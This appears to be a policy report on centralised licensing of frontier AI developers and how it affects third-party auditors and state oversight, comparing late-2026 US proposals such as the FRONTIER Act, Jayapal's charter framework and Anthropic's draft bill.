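# Centralised licensing of frontier AI and its effect on third-party auditing and local oversight

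## What licensing, auditing and local oversight are, and how one affects the others

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by the computing power they use in training, their revenue or their spending. Several kinds of outside body can check what these companies do. A national government can make its approval a condition of doing business. Private auditors and evaluators can test models and examine company practices. States, provinces and cities can pass their own rules, investigate and go to court.

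Centralised licensing gives the national government a veto over frontier AI. This may reduce outside scrutiny by leaving auditors without customers and states without jurisdiction, an effect usually called crowding out. Outside scrutiny here means scrutiny by anyone other than the developer and the licensing authority. The regulator may also increase it by requiring developers to hire auditors or open their systems to them, which is called crowding in.

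### What a licence is

A licence is a public authority's permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. The authority can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it. An American vaccine maker, for instance, cannot sell a vaccine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the clinical studies and manufacturing details it submits and, in some cases, inspected the plant.

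Several milder policies resemble licensing. A disclosure duty requires a company to release information, usually to the public. Registration requires a company to tell a government agency about itself or its product before it acts, but the company does not need the agency's approval. Certification is a statement by an organisation, often a private one, that a person or product meets a standard. Unless the law requires a certificate, a product without one is still legal, though it may sell less well.

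*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) separates registration from licensing by how much an official must deliberate before the company can proceed, though it acknowledges that the line is blurry. Its example is American pesticide "registration", which is a licence despite its name because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs against benefits before it approves a product. The paper adds that a disclosure duty can have the same effect as licensing if compliance costs so much that only a few firms can afford to build AI.

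The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes a borderline case of licensing in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). Developers would file details of their most advanced models with a national registry: training compute, data sources, number of parameters, the tests they ran and the risks they know of. The proposal sets no required standards or compulsory tests. But commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch". The registry would lack a licensing authority's power to refuse a model on its merits, but would have something close to its power to revoke a licence.

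Licensing can also be de facto, meaning that it is voluntary in law but developers do not release a model without the government's consent. The effect on auditors and local overseers depends less on what the statute calls the arrangement than on whether an authority can stop a release, and on what grounds.

A government can license developers, the release of individual models, or auditors. Guha and colleagues describe a 2023 Senate bill to license developers, which would have required dominant generative AI platforms to hold a licence to operate and their executives to certify compliance every year. They also describe a proposal for licences "to widely deploy" a particular frontier model, which a developer would earn by showing that the model met safety standards. When the government licenses auditors, it decides which private organisations are qualified to assess developers. These are often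 called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

A regulator that licenses developers has to review each company periodically, while one that licenses models has to make a decision at every release. Guha and colleagues point out that developers often update deployed systems, sometimes in ways that change how the systems behave, so a regulator that licenses models also has to decide which updates need new approval.

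Regulators also have to choose when in a model's development to require a licence. Gregory Smith of the RAND Corporation, in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), divides the making of a frontier model into hardware, training and deployment, and argues for requirements at each stage, whether under one licence or several. In his example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. He wants requirements to start this early because a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured cluster before any deployment licence applied. He suggests requiring information security, testing during training and before release, and monitoring after release.

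If the licensing authority bases its decision on tests done by private auditors, it is delegating that testing, and the auditors become part of the licensing system.

### What auditors do, and what they need to see

A third-party auditor is a body outside both the developer and the government that checks the developer's claims or practices against a standard. (Some writers also count government testers such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models.) The word "audit" covers several tasks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or a company, from verification, which establishes whether a specific claim is true. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses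 compliance reviews, which check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the published set of rules it uses to assess and limit severe risks from its models. Judging whether the framework itself is any good is a separate task, which the paper calls an adequacy review.

A hypothetical developer's framework might forbid the release of any model that gives substantial help with building a biological weapon. An evaluator would try to get such help from the model. A verifier might check the company's statement that it ran its own tests on the final version rather than an earlier one. A compliance reviewer would find out whether the people required to sign off on the results did so before launch. An adequacy reviewer could conclude that the rule was much too vague about what counts as "substantial" help, even though the company had followed it.

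Each job needs its own kind of access. Black-box access means sending the model inputs and reading its outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its internal activity, and gray-box access falls between the two. An evaluator can do a good deal with black-box access, but Brundage and colleagues argue that estimating worst-case risk also requires a version of the model with its safeguards removed, since a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. Verifying a claim about training compute requires allocation logs and training records, which an evaluator cannot get by testing the model.

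The important information for a compliance review is about people and procedures. Homewood and colleagues sort it into structural information (organisation charts, public documents), procedural information (internal reports), operational information (staff interviews, outside inquiries) and technical information (monitoring systems, code). The most limited review they outline uses only structural sources. From these, a reviewer would learn how the company intends to govern itself but little about whether it follows those intentions in practice.

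Developers currently decide who gets access to their systems and how much. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only black-box access, and all of them depended on the companies' goodwill for any further access.

Governments can do some auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine high-risk US regimes, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, and found that public bodies were more heavily involved where potential harm was high, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. For advanced AI, it recommends that public bodies take part directly in gray- and white-box tests, and that private firms under public oversight handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security. The study examined who audits under which conditions but did not measure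 whether the audits worked, so the recommendation rests on that match seeming sensible.

### State and local bodies, and preemption

A local oversight body is a state, provincial or city authority with power to make rules, investigate or sue. The standard American example is a state attorney general, who can often act under general consumer protection law even where the state has no AI statute. Local bodies can also collect incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), an article from a telecommunications news outlet, describes a Utah bill that combined several of these functions. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill failed in the state senate, but it shows how a state can add to an auditor's work, since incident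 reports and lawsuits bring up problems that nobody thought to include in the auditor's contract.

National law can displace state or local law, which is called preemption. It takes two main forms: a federal floor, which lets states be stricter than the national rule, and a federal ceiling, which does not. For example, if national law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and a state required reports within three, the state's rule would stand under a floor but be preempted under a ceiling. Lawmakers can also limit preemption to certain subjects, or add savings clauses that list the kinds of state law they mean to preserve.

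The choice is before Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It also describes a November plan by one of the bill's sponsors to turn that bar into a floor. A floor would be hard to apply because somebody must decide whether a state law that differs from the national one is more protective. Where a national statute does not address state law, courts may still set aside a state rule that directly conflicts with it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center would leave direct conflicts to that ordinary process.

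Licensing and preemption are separate decisions. Congress could license developers and leave all state laws in place, or forbid state AI laws without licensing anyone. Because proposals often combine the two, it is easy to mistake the effects of preemption for effects of licensing.

### Five channels of influence

A central licence can affect outside scrutiny through legal power, access to information, demand and funding, liability, and skilled staff. Each of these effects can strengthen or weaken that scrutiny.

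Licensing affects auditing and local oversight most directly through legal power. A licensing statute with a ceiling could strip states of the authority to require audits, as the FRONTIER Act's original clause would for new duties. But a national statute can also give outsiders legal protection they lack. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers to create safe harbours, meaning protection from legal claims, for researchers and auditors who test AI systems in good faith and follow established practice. A licensing law would be a natural place for one.

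Auditors' access to information depends largely on who may read what the developer files. In Hadfield's registry, the filings would be confidential to the government. She notes that public transparency rules could run alongside the registry, but without them a developer could answer an auditor's questions by saying that the authorities have already seen everything. By contrast, sponsors of clinical trials must register them, and the FDA shares the data on a public website for patients and doctors. However, Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of sampled trials broke the federal reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing the offenders.

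Whether there are any auditors depends on demand and funding. Brundage and colleagues observe that consumer-goods companies pay for voluntary certification when customers avoid products without it. If an official licence came to satisfy those customers, a developer would have less reason to pay for a voluntary audit as well, particularly as outside reviews also take up managers' and lawyers' time. Legal mandates can instead increase demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues attribute the spread of independent product-testing laboratories partly to regulation, and say that full participation has often required a legal mandate. Stein and colleagues suggest paying for external auditors from public budgets and industry fees, which could include a licence fee.

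Liability influences companies through their fear of being sued, and a favourable audit helps them in court as evidence of reasonable care. If the law treated a licence as a complete defence, the audit would lose that use, and a state attorney general's lawsuit might fail at the outset. European product safety law avoids this by requiring manufacturers to base a declaration of compliance on testing and keeping them legally responsible if the product proves unsafe. Insurers consider the test evidence when setting prices, according to Brundage and colleagues, which gives manufacturers another reason to have it.

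The last channel is skilled staff. Smith wrote in early 2024 that machine-learning expertise was concentrated in industry and academia and lacking in the federal government. Stein and colleagues give what they call a rough estimate that a public auditing body in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees. A new authority on that scale would recruit from the same small pool as the audit firms. It is unclear how badly this would hurt the firms, since governments have trouble matching private salaries. Public bodies can also enlarge the pool, and Stein and colleagues recommend that government AI safety institutes run training programmes and share testing standards with private evaluators.

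### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation, using illustrative rather than measured figures, shows how much these effects could matter. Suppose a model has a serious flaw. A central regulator catches it with probability p, and outside checkers (auditors and local bodies together) catch it with probability q. If the two succeed or fail independently, the flaw escapes both with probability (1 − p)(1 − q).

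| Arrangement | p | q | Share of flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checkers alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Regulator added, outside checking unchanged | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Regulator added, outside checking falls | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Regulator added, compelled access improves outside checking | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.09 |

Even with heavy crowding out, the licence in this example cuts the share of flaws missed from 0.50 to 0.27. That is still nearly twice the 0.15 that would be missed under the same licence if outside checking had held up. A supporter and a critic of licensing could agree on these numbers and still argue, because the supporter compares 0.27 with 0.50 and the critic with 0.15.

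When does a licence do better than no licence at all? Write q₀ for the outside detection rate before licensing and q₁ for the rate afterwards. Licensing reduces the number of missed flaws if

(1 − p)(1 − q₁) < 1 − q₀.

If crowding out is complete, q₁ is zero and the condition becomes p > q₀, so the regulator alone must catch a larger share of flaws than the outside checkers did. With p = 0.7 and q₀ = 0.5, the condition holds and the missed share is 0.30. A weaker regulator meets the condition only if some outside checking survives, with q₁ above (q₀ − p)/(1 − p). With p = 0.3 and q₀ = 0.5, that threshold is about 0.29. If outside detection fell below it, the country would catch fewer flaws than it did before it had a regulator.

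The calculation treats all flaws as equally serious and counts only whether they are detected. Counting only detection understates the value of a licensing authority, which can block a release when it finds a flaw, whereas an auditor may only be able to tell the client.

It overstates how well the combined system works if the checks are not independent. Auditors who never examine the model and only reread the regulator's file might confirm everything the regulator found and look competent. But they would not find a flaw that the regulator missed, because it is not in the file, so the missed share would stay near 0.3 however diligently they read. Two bodies that run the same standard test have a milder version of this problem, since both miss whatever the test misses.

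Food safety tests come closer to being independent of one another. Brundage and colleagues describe how dairy farmers and cooperatives test raw milk, processing plants test it again on arrival, and government inspectors take random samples along the supply chain. The methods and incentives differ at each stage, so another test has a fair chance of catching contamination that one test misses. For AI, the value of outside checkers depends on what share of the regulator's missed flaws they catch. If they catch one in five, the share of flaws that go undetected in the example falls from 0.30 to 0.24, and if they catch half, it falls to 0.15.

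## Who would be licensed under the laws and proposals of December 2026

No federal law in the United States requires a licence to build or release a frontier model. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and in early December Keith said there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. The White House has relied on executive orders and voluntary pledges, including a June 2026 order and a September accord with six companies.

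The proposals in Congress differ on who would need permission. One would license developers and require approval for their riskier systems. The leading House bill would license some auditors and let developers release models without approval, but include an emergency power to stop them. A draft that the AI company Anthropic has circulated would only require evaluators to register.

| Instrument | Who needs permission | Role of outside checkers | What states keep | Status in early December 2026 |
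|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Charter framework | Every AI company, plus high-risk systems before release | Certified nonprofits may test systems in use | Stricter laws; enforcement of federal rules | Framework, no bill |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | IVOs | Every large developer hires an IVO | Laws on deployment and use; others return after three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | IVOs | Annual audits for large developers; IVO assessments for very large ones | Enforcement of federal rules; no new duties on developers in three subjects | House bill |
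| FRONTIER Act, November rewrite | IVOs (no change reported) | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models | More protective laws | Summary only |
| Anthropic's draft | Nobody; evaluators register | Periodic evaluation of developers and models | Loses some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incidents | Private draft |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | No licence announced | Outside checks on developers' work | Stricter laws | Outline, text to come |
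| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Illinois adds independent audits | FRONTIER's original clause targets all three | Law; New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Certifiers (SB 813) and auditors (AB 1405) | Certify developers; carry out audits under state law | State proposals | Introduced in 2025 |

### A charter for developers

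Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, published the most demanding proposal on 1 October. Under her National AI Charter framework, every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the country, much as a national bank does. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, while a new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would decide on smaller companies. Charters would need reapproval every ten years.

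The conditions go well beyond safety. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. Jayapal confirmed in an interview on 1 December that Amazon would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*).

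The framework would license high-risk systems as well as companies. Developers of these systems would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government testing facilities and obtain federal approval before release. Because the government would run the tests, private auditors would have no part in the release decision. After release, certified nonprofits could test systems in use alongside officials. This could be a gain for those nonprofits, because developers now decide who gets access. Commercial audit firms would gain nothing from the provision, and whoever certifies the nonprofits would control which critics get access.

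Under the Jayapal bill, federal inspectors could trigger an emergency shutdown, and a company could lose its charter for egregious conduct. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* likens losing the charter to a corporate death penalty.

Even so, the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) promises that the charter rules would not preempt or replace state and local laws. States could adopt stricter protections, their attorneys general could enforce the federal requirements, and a bipartisan council of attorneys general would advise the new authority. The press release adds that conduct that is already illegal would also be a charter violation. If that includes breaches of state law, a state attorney general who won a case could put the company's right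 to operate at risk, which would make local enforcement more powerful than it is today.

The framework does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast notes. Read literally, the requirement could reach thousands of firms that do no frontier AI work. Approval by Congress is also an odd form of licensing, since a legislature votes along party lines and has no technical staff comparable to a regulator's.

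The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require permission only for the model. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit their systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

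Other proposals would let the government forbid or halt AI work without creating a standing licence. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

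### Licences for auditors in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported five original co-sponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. By mid-November, Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors.

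The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below. The Act measures revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
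| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Published safety framework; annual compliance audit; registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts the top tier at roughly five companies.

Under the registration duty, the Commerce Department would learn who the large developers are, but it would not gain a licensing authority's power to veto their models. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the department no grounds to turn down a developer that files truthfully and pays.

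The bill gives auditors two roles, which match the compliance and adequacy reviews that Homewood and colleagues distinguish. For the compliance review, each large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. The auditor must have demonstrated competence but does not need a licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, though the developer may insist on precautions, such as having the auditor read documents on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

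The IVO, by contrast, judges whether the framework and the company's other safety practices achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The IVO must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.

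A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would grant the IVO licences. Each applicant would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, methods, staff qualifications and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk mitigation in the models it assesses. The second finding may be impossible if "ensure" is read strictly, because no current test can guarantee that a model's safeguards will hold. The Under Secretary would then have to read the word more loosely to license anyone.

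The bill also lists findings that require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence: a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow it, a loss of independence, obsolete methods or a breach of the IVO's statutory duties. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

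If an IVO approved a developer's defences against cyber misuse and they were found six months later never to have worked, the IVO would lose its licence for missing the flaw, even if it had worked carefully. This gives IVOs a strong reason to look hard for flaws, and perhaps also to pad their reports with every weakness they can imagine. The bill sets no grace period for a developer whose IVO loses its licence, so the Under Secretary's regulations would have to supply one.

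A licensed IVO would be immune from suits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, unless a victim proved by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Ordinary negligence would not make it liable for damages. The immunity does not cover developers, so an IVO's approval would not by itself protect its client.

An IVO cannot stop a release, but if it determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, who can also act without a referral, can then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. The first order is provisional and lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding. Breaking an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations.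 Section 8 would be the only way for any federal officer, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

The ordinary penalties are smaller, at up to $1 million per violation per day. A very large developer that refused to hire an IVO for a year could owe $365 million, about a fifth of its average annual revenue if it was exactly at the $5 billion threshold. A large developer that failed to register for a year would owe $3.65 million.

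The bill allows 180 days for writing the IVO rules. Developers then have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the first one with room for a client is licensed. Even if that licence were issued as soon as the rules were finished, a developer could wait about eighteen months after enactment before hiring an IVO. If no qualified firm applied, the duty would never begin. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether enough IVOs exist and how independent they are.

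### What FRONTIER leaves to the states

State attorneys general can opt in to the federal scheme. Those who do receive incident reports and IVO assessments, and can sue developers for penalties and injunctions. But they would have less power than federal officials. If the US Attorney General sues first, a state cannot bring its own case over the same violations while the federal one is pending. If the state sues first, its case pauses when the US Attorney General sues. Only the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General have an express right to see an IVO's unredacted report. A state attorney general who thinks a redaction goes too far can ask the Under Secretary to rule on it.

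The states would give up some of their lawmaking power in exchange for this role. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives text bars states and their subdivisions from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The bill defines the auditing subject to include any requirement that a developer obtain certification, registration or other approval in connection with training or releasing a model, as far as the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. It also covers any duty to give assessors access to weights, training data or test results. A state could therefore neither license developers on these grounds nor force them to open their systems to auditors.

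FRONTIER regulates only developers above 10^26 operations, but Section 9 shields every entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model from state rules, except those that only deploy one. If a model trained below the threshold turned out to be very good at designing pathogens, the bill would not require an audit, and a state could not require one either. The Under Secretary could not close this gap by lowering the threshold, because the bill only allows increases. That is a strange choice when algorithms keep improving and a given capability takes less computing power every year.

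The bill also fails to define "new". The word could mean obligations that states adopt after the Act passes, in which case earlier state laws would survive, or it could mean any obligation beyond the federal ones. The sponsors evidently intend the wider reading. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause is aimed at closely related state laws on frontier safety and names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A court might still begin with the ordinary meaning of the word.

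States would keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, rules for those who deploy or use AI systems, laws that protect minors, and control over their own purchases. A state could probably still refuse to buy an AI system unless its developer had passed an independent audit, which would create some demand for audits even if no law required them.

### From the June draft to the November rewrite

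FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft also relied on licensed IVOs, but it had the director of CAISI license them, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains, and required every large frontier developer to hire at least one. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* put CAISI's proposed budget at $100 million a year, up from $15 million. Under FRONTIER, the Under Secretary issues the licences, and only the top tier has to hire an IVO. That shrinks the market for licensed auditors to perhaps five clients, though unlicensed firms can also get work from the large tier through the annual compliance audits.

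The thresholds also changed. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the June draft counted a company as large if it had trained a frontier model and earned at least $500 million a year. A well-funded laboratory with no product could fall outside that definition even if its models were very dangerous. *Congress moves at tech pace* credits FRONTIER with closing this gap because its lowest tier has no revenue test, but FRONTIER closes it only for disclosure and incident reporting. A laboratory with billions from investors but no sales would still escape the annual audit, which applies from $50 million in revenue, and the IVO assessment, which applies from $5 billion.

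FRONTIER would bar a narrower range of state laws than the June draft, though it is harsher in another respect. The draft would have displaced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Trahan, these included a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. FRONTIER would bar state laws only on three subjects connected with catastrophic risk.

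The June bar, however, would have expired three years after enactment. FRONTIER's bar has no end date, so states would have to persuade Congress to change the law before they could regulate these subjects again. The two provisions are easy to confuse. On 1 December Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, criticised a three-year preemption provision in what Keith calls the "Frontier AI Act", saying three years was "a lifetime in AI", but FRONTIER as introduced has no such limit.

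Trahan has since released a new section-by-section summary, dated 19 November, that replaces the clause with what she calls "floor preemption" (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and impose disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement (using AI to develop its own successors with few people involved). Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

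A federal floor could create more work for auditors. Illinois could keep an audit requirement stricter than the federal one, and another state might require an IVO-style assessment of developers outside the top tier. But the change exists only in summary, and how much state law survives will depend on the exact wording. For instance, a state that wants weekly incident summaries instead of 72-hour reports would struggle to show that its rule is more protective.

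### Registered evaluators and a judge

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October, replaces the auditor's licence with registration and the Secretary's emergency order with a court order. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Commerce Department and undergo regular outside evaluation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces the draft to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. It would therefore cover a laboratory with a large research budget but no revenue, which FRONTIER's audit duties would not.

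Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. These rules resemble FRONTIER's, but CNA and Baker Botts, in their accounts of the draft, mention no official review of an evaluator's methods comparable to the Under Secretary's review of an IVO's plan. If registration involves only signing up, the government would learn who the evaluators are but little about how good they are.

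The power to stop a model is also weaker. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, and no other agency could intervene. The judge could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. FRONTIER uses the same figures but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it.

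The bills also differ in when the courts get involved. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary can order a model halted immediately, and courts can hear only constitutional claims against the order until it becomes final. Under Anthropic's draft, which would regulate Anthropic itself among other companies, the government has to convince a judge before it can halt a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER, and this comparison supports his assessment.

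The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same three subjects that Section 9 of FRONTIER covers. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so its position on overriding these state laws depends on whether the draft counts as strong.

Another House group wants federal rules that would not displace stricter state ones. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy says the bill "brings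 in an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. The announcement does not mention licences for developers or auditors.

There is no bill text yet, and Beyer says the sponsors are still consulting experts and the relevant committees. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different measure with the same name, which would set up a process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test and verify models.

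The Senate may produce another proposal. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions a draft on catastrophic AI risk by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but gives no details.

### The state laws

While Congress is still drafting legislation, the binding American rules for frontier developers are state laws, which require disclosure but not a licence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require an audit, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors. The FRONTIER Act borrows much from this model, including the requirement that a company write a framework and follow it.

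New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. The sponsors of the June draft said it would turn these three laws into national standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection, with state attorneys general helping to enforce them. If FRONTIER's original Section 9 had become law, and the sponsors' reading of it was right, the states whose laws were the models for the federal rules would have lost the power to improve on those rules.

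Two California bills from 2025 covered those who certify or audit AI. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before auditing under state law, and would let people report auditors' misconduct. FRONTIER's sponsors included neither bill in the examples of state frontier-safety statutes they gave in July.

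SB 813 would give developers a reason to seek certification and make the certifier's judgement valuable to them in court. AB 1405 would show the public who the auditors are and give clients somewhere to complain, but it would not create demand for audits by itself. It would matter more as other state laws came to require audits.

### After the November elections

The midterm elections changed which of these proposals can advance. Lau and colleagues report incoming Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. H.R. 9925 lapses when this Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A Democratic House is more likely to start from Trahan's version than from Obernolte's, which makes a permanent ceiling on state audit laws less likely than it was in July. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state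 legislator, will also join the House, and Crowell & Moring list independently verified safety standards among his proposals.

However, Democrats cannot pass a law alone. A Senate minority can usually block a bill that lacks 60 votes, so four Republicans would have to join them. President Trump has publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the AI industry and can veto what passes, and the new majorities are short of the two-thirds needed to override him. The chance of a law requiring every AI company to have a licence therefore looks remote. Bills with Republican sponsors, such as the SAFE AI Act or a revised FRONTIER Act with Obernolte's support, have a better chance, and neither would require developers to get approval before a release.

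The sponsors were still explaining their plans in early December. Jayapal presented hers at a conference in Washington on 1 December, and it remained a framework without bill text.

States may move faster. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats took six governorships from Republicans, won full control of six more state governments and gained the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Several of the federal proposals depend on state attorneys general. Under FRONTIER's scheme, for example, an attorney general who does not opt in receives no reports and brings no cases. In Utah, Fiefia plans to bring back his AI safety bill in the coming session.

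## The case that auditors need a licensing authority behind them

One argument for licensing frontier developers is that outside audits have little force without it. Under a private contract, the developer decides what an auditor sees and what happens to the findings. A developer that needed a licence would have to give auditors access to its systems to get one, and a bad enough finding could stop a release. Companies would then buy audits regularly, and their spending would support a profession of auditors.

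### Two plans from 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes an early and detailed case for licensing. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that models spread quickly after a leak or theft. A regulator that acts only after a release may therefore act too late.

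In this plan, outside experts would help write the safety standards and examine the models. The proposed minimum standards included independent scrutiny, risk assessments, rules tying deployment to the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. A developer would have to meet these standards to get and keep a licence to deploy a model widely, so it could lose the licence if it turned the outside experts away. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted governments to build up a market of testing and auditing organisations, partly through what they require when they buy AI systems.

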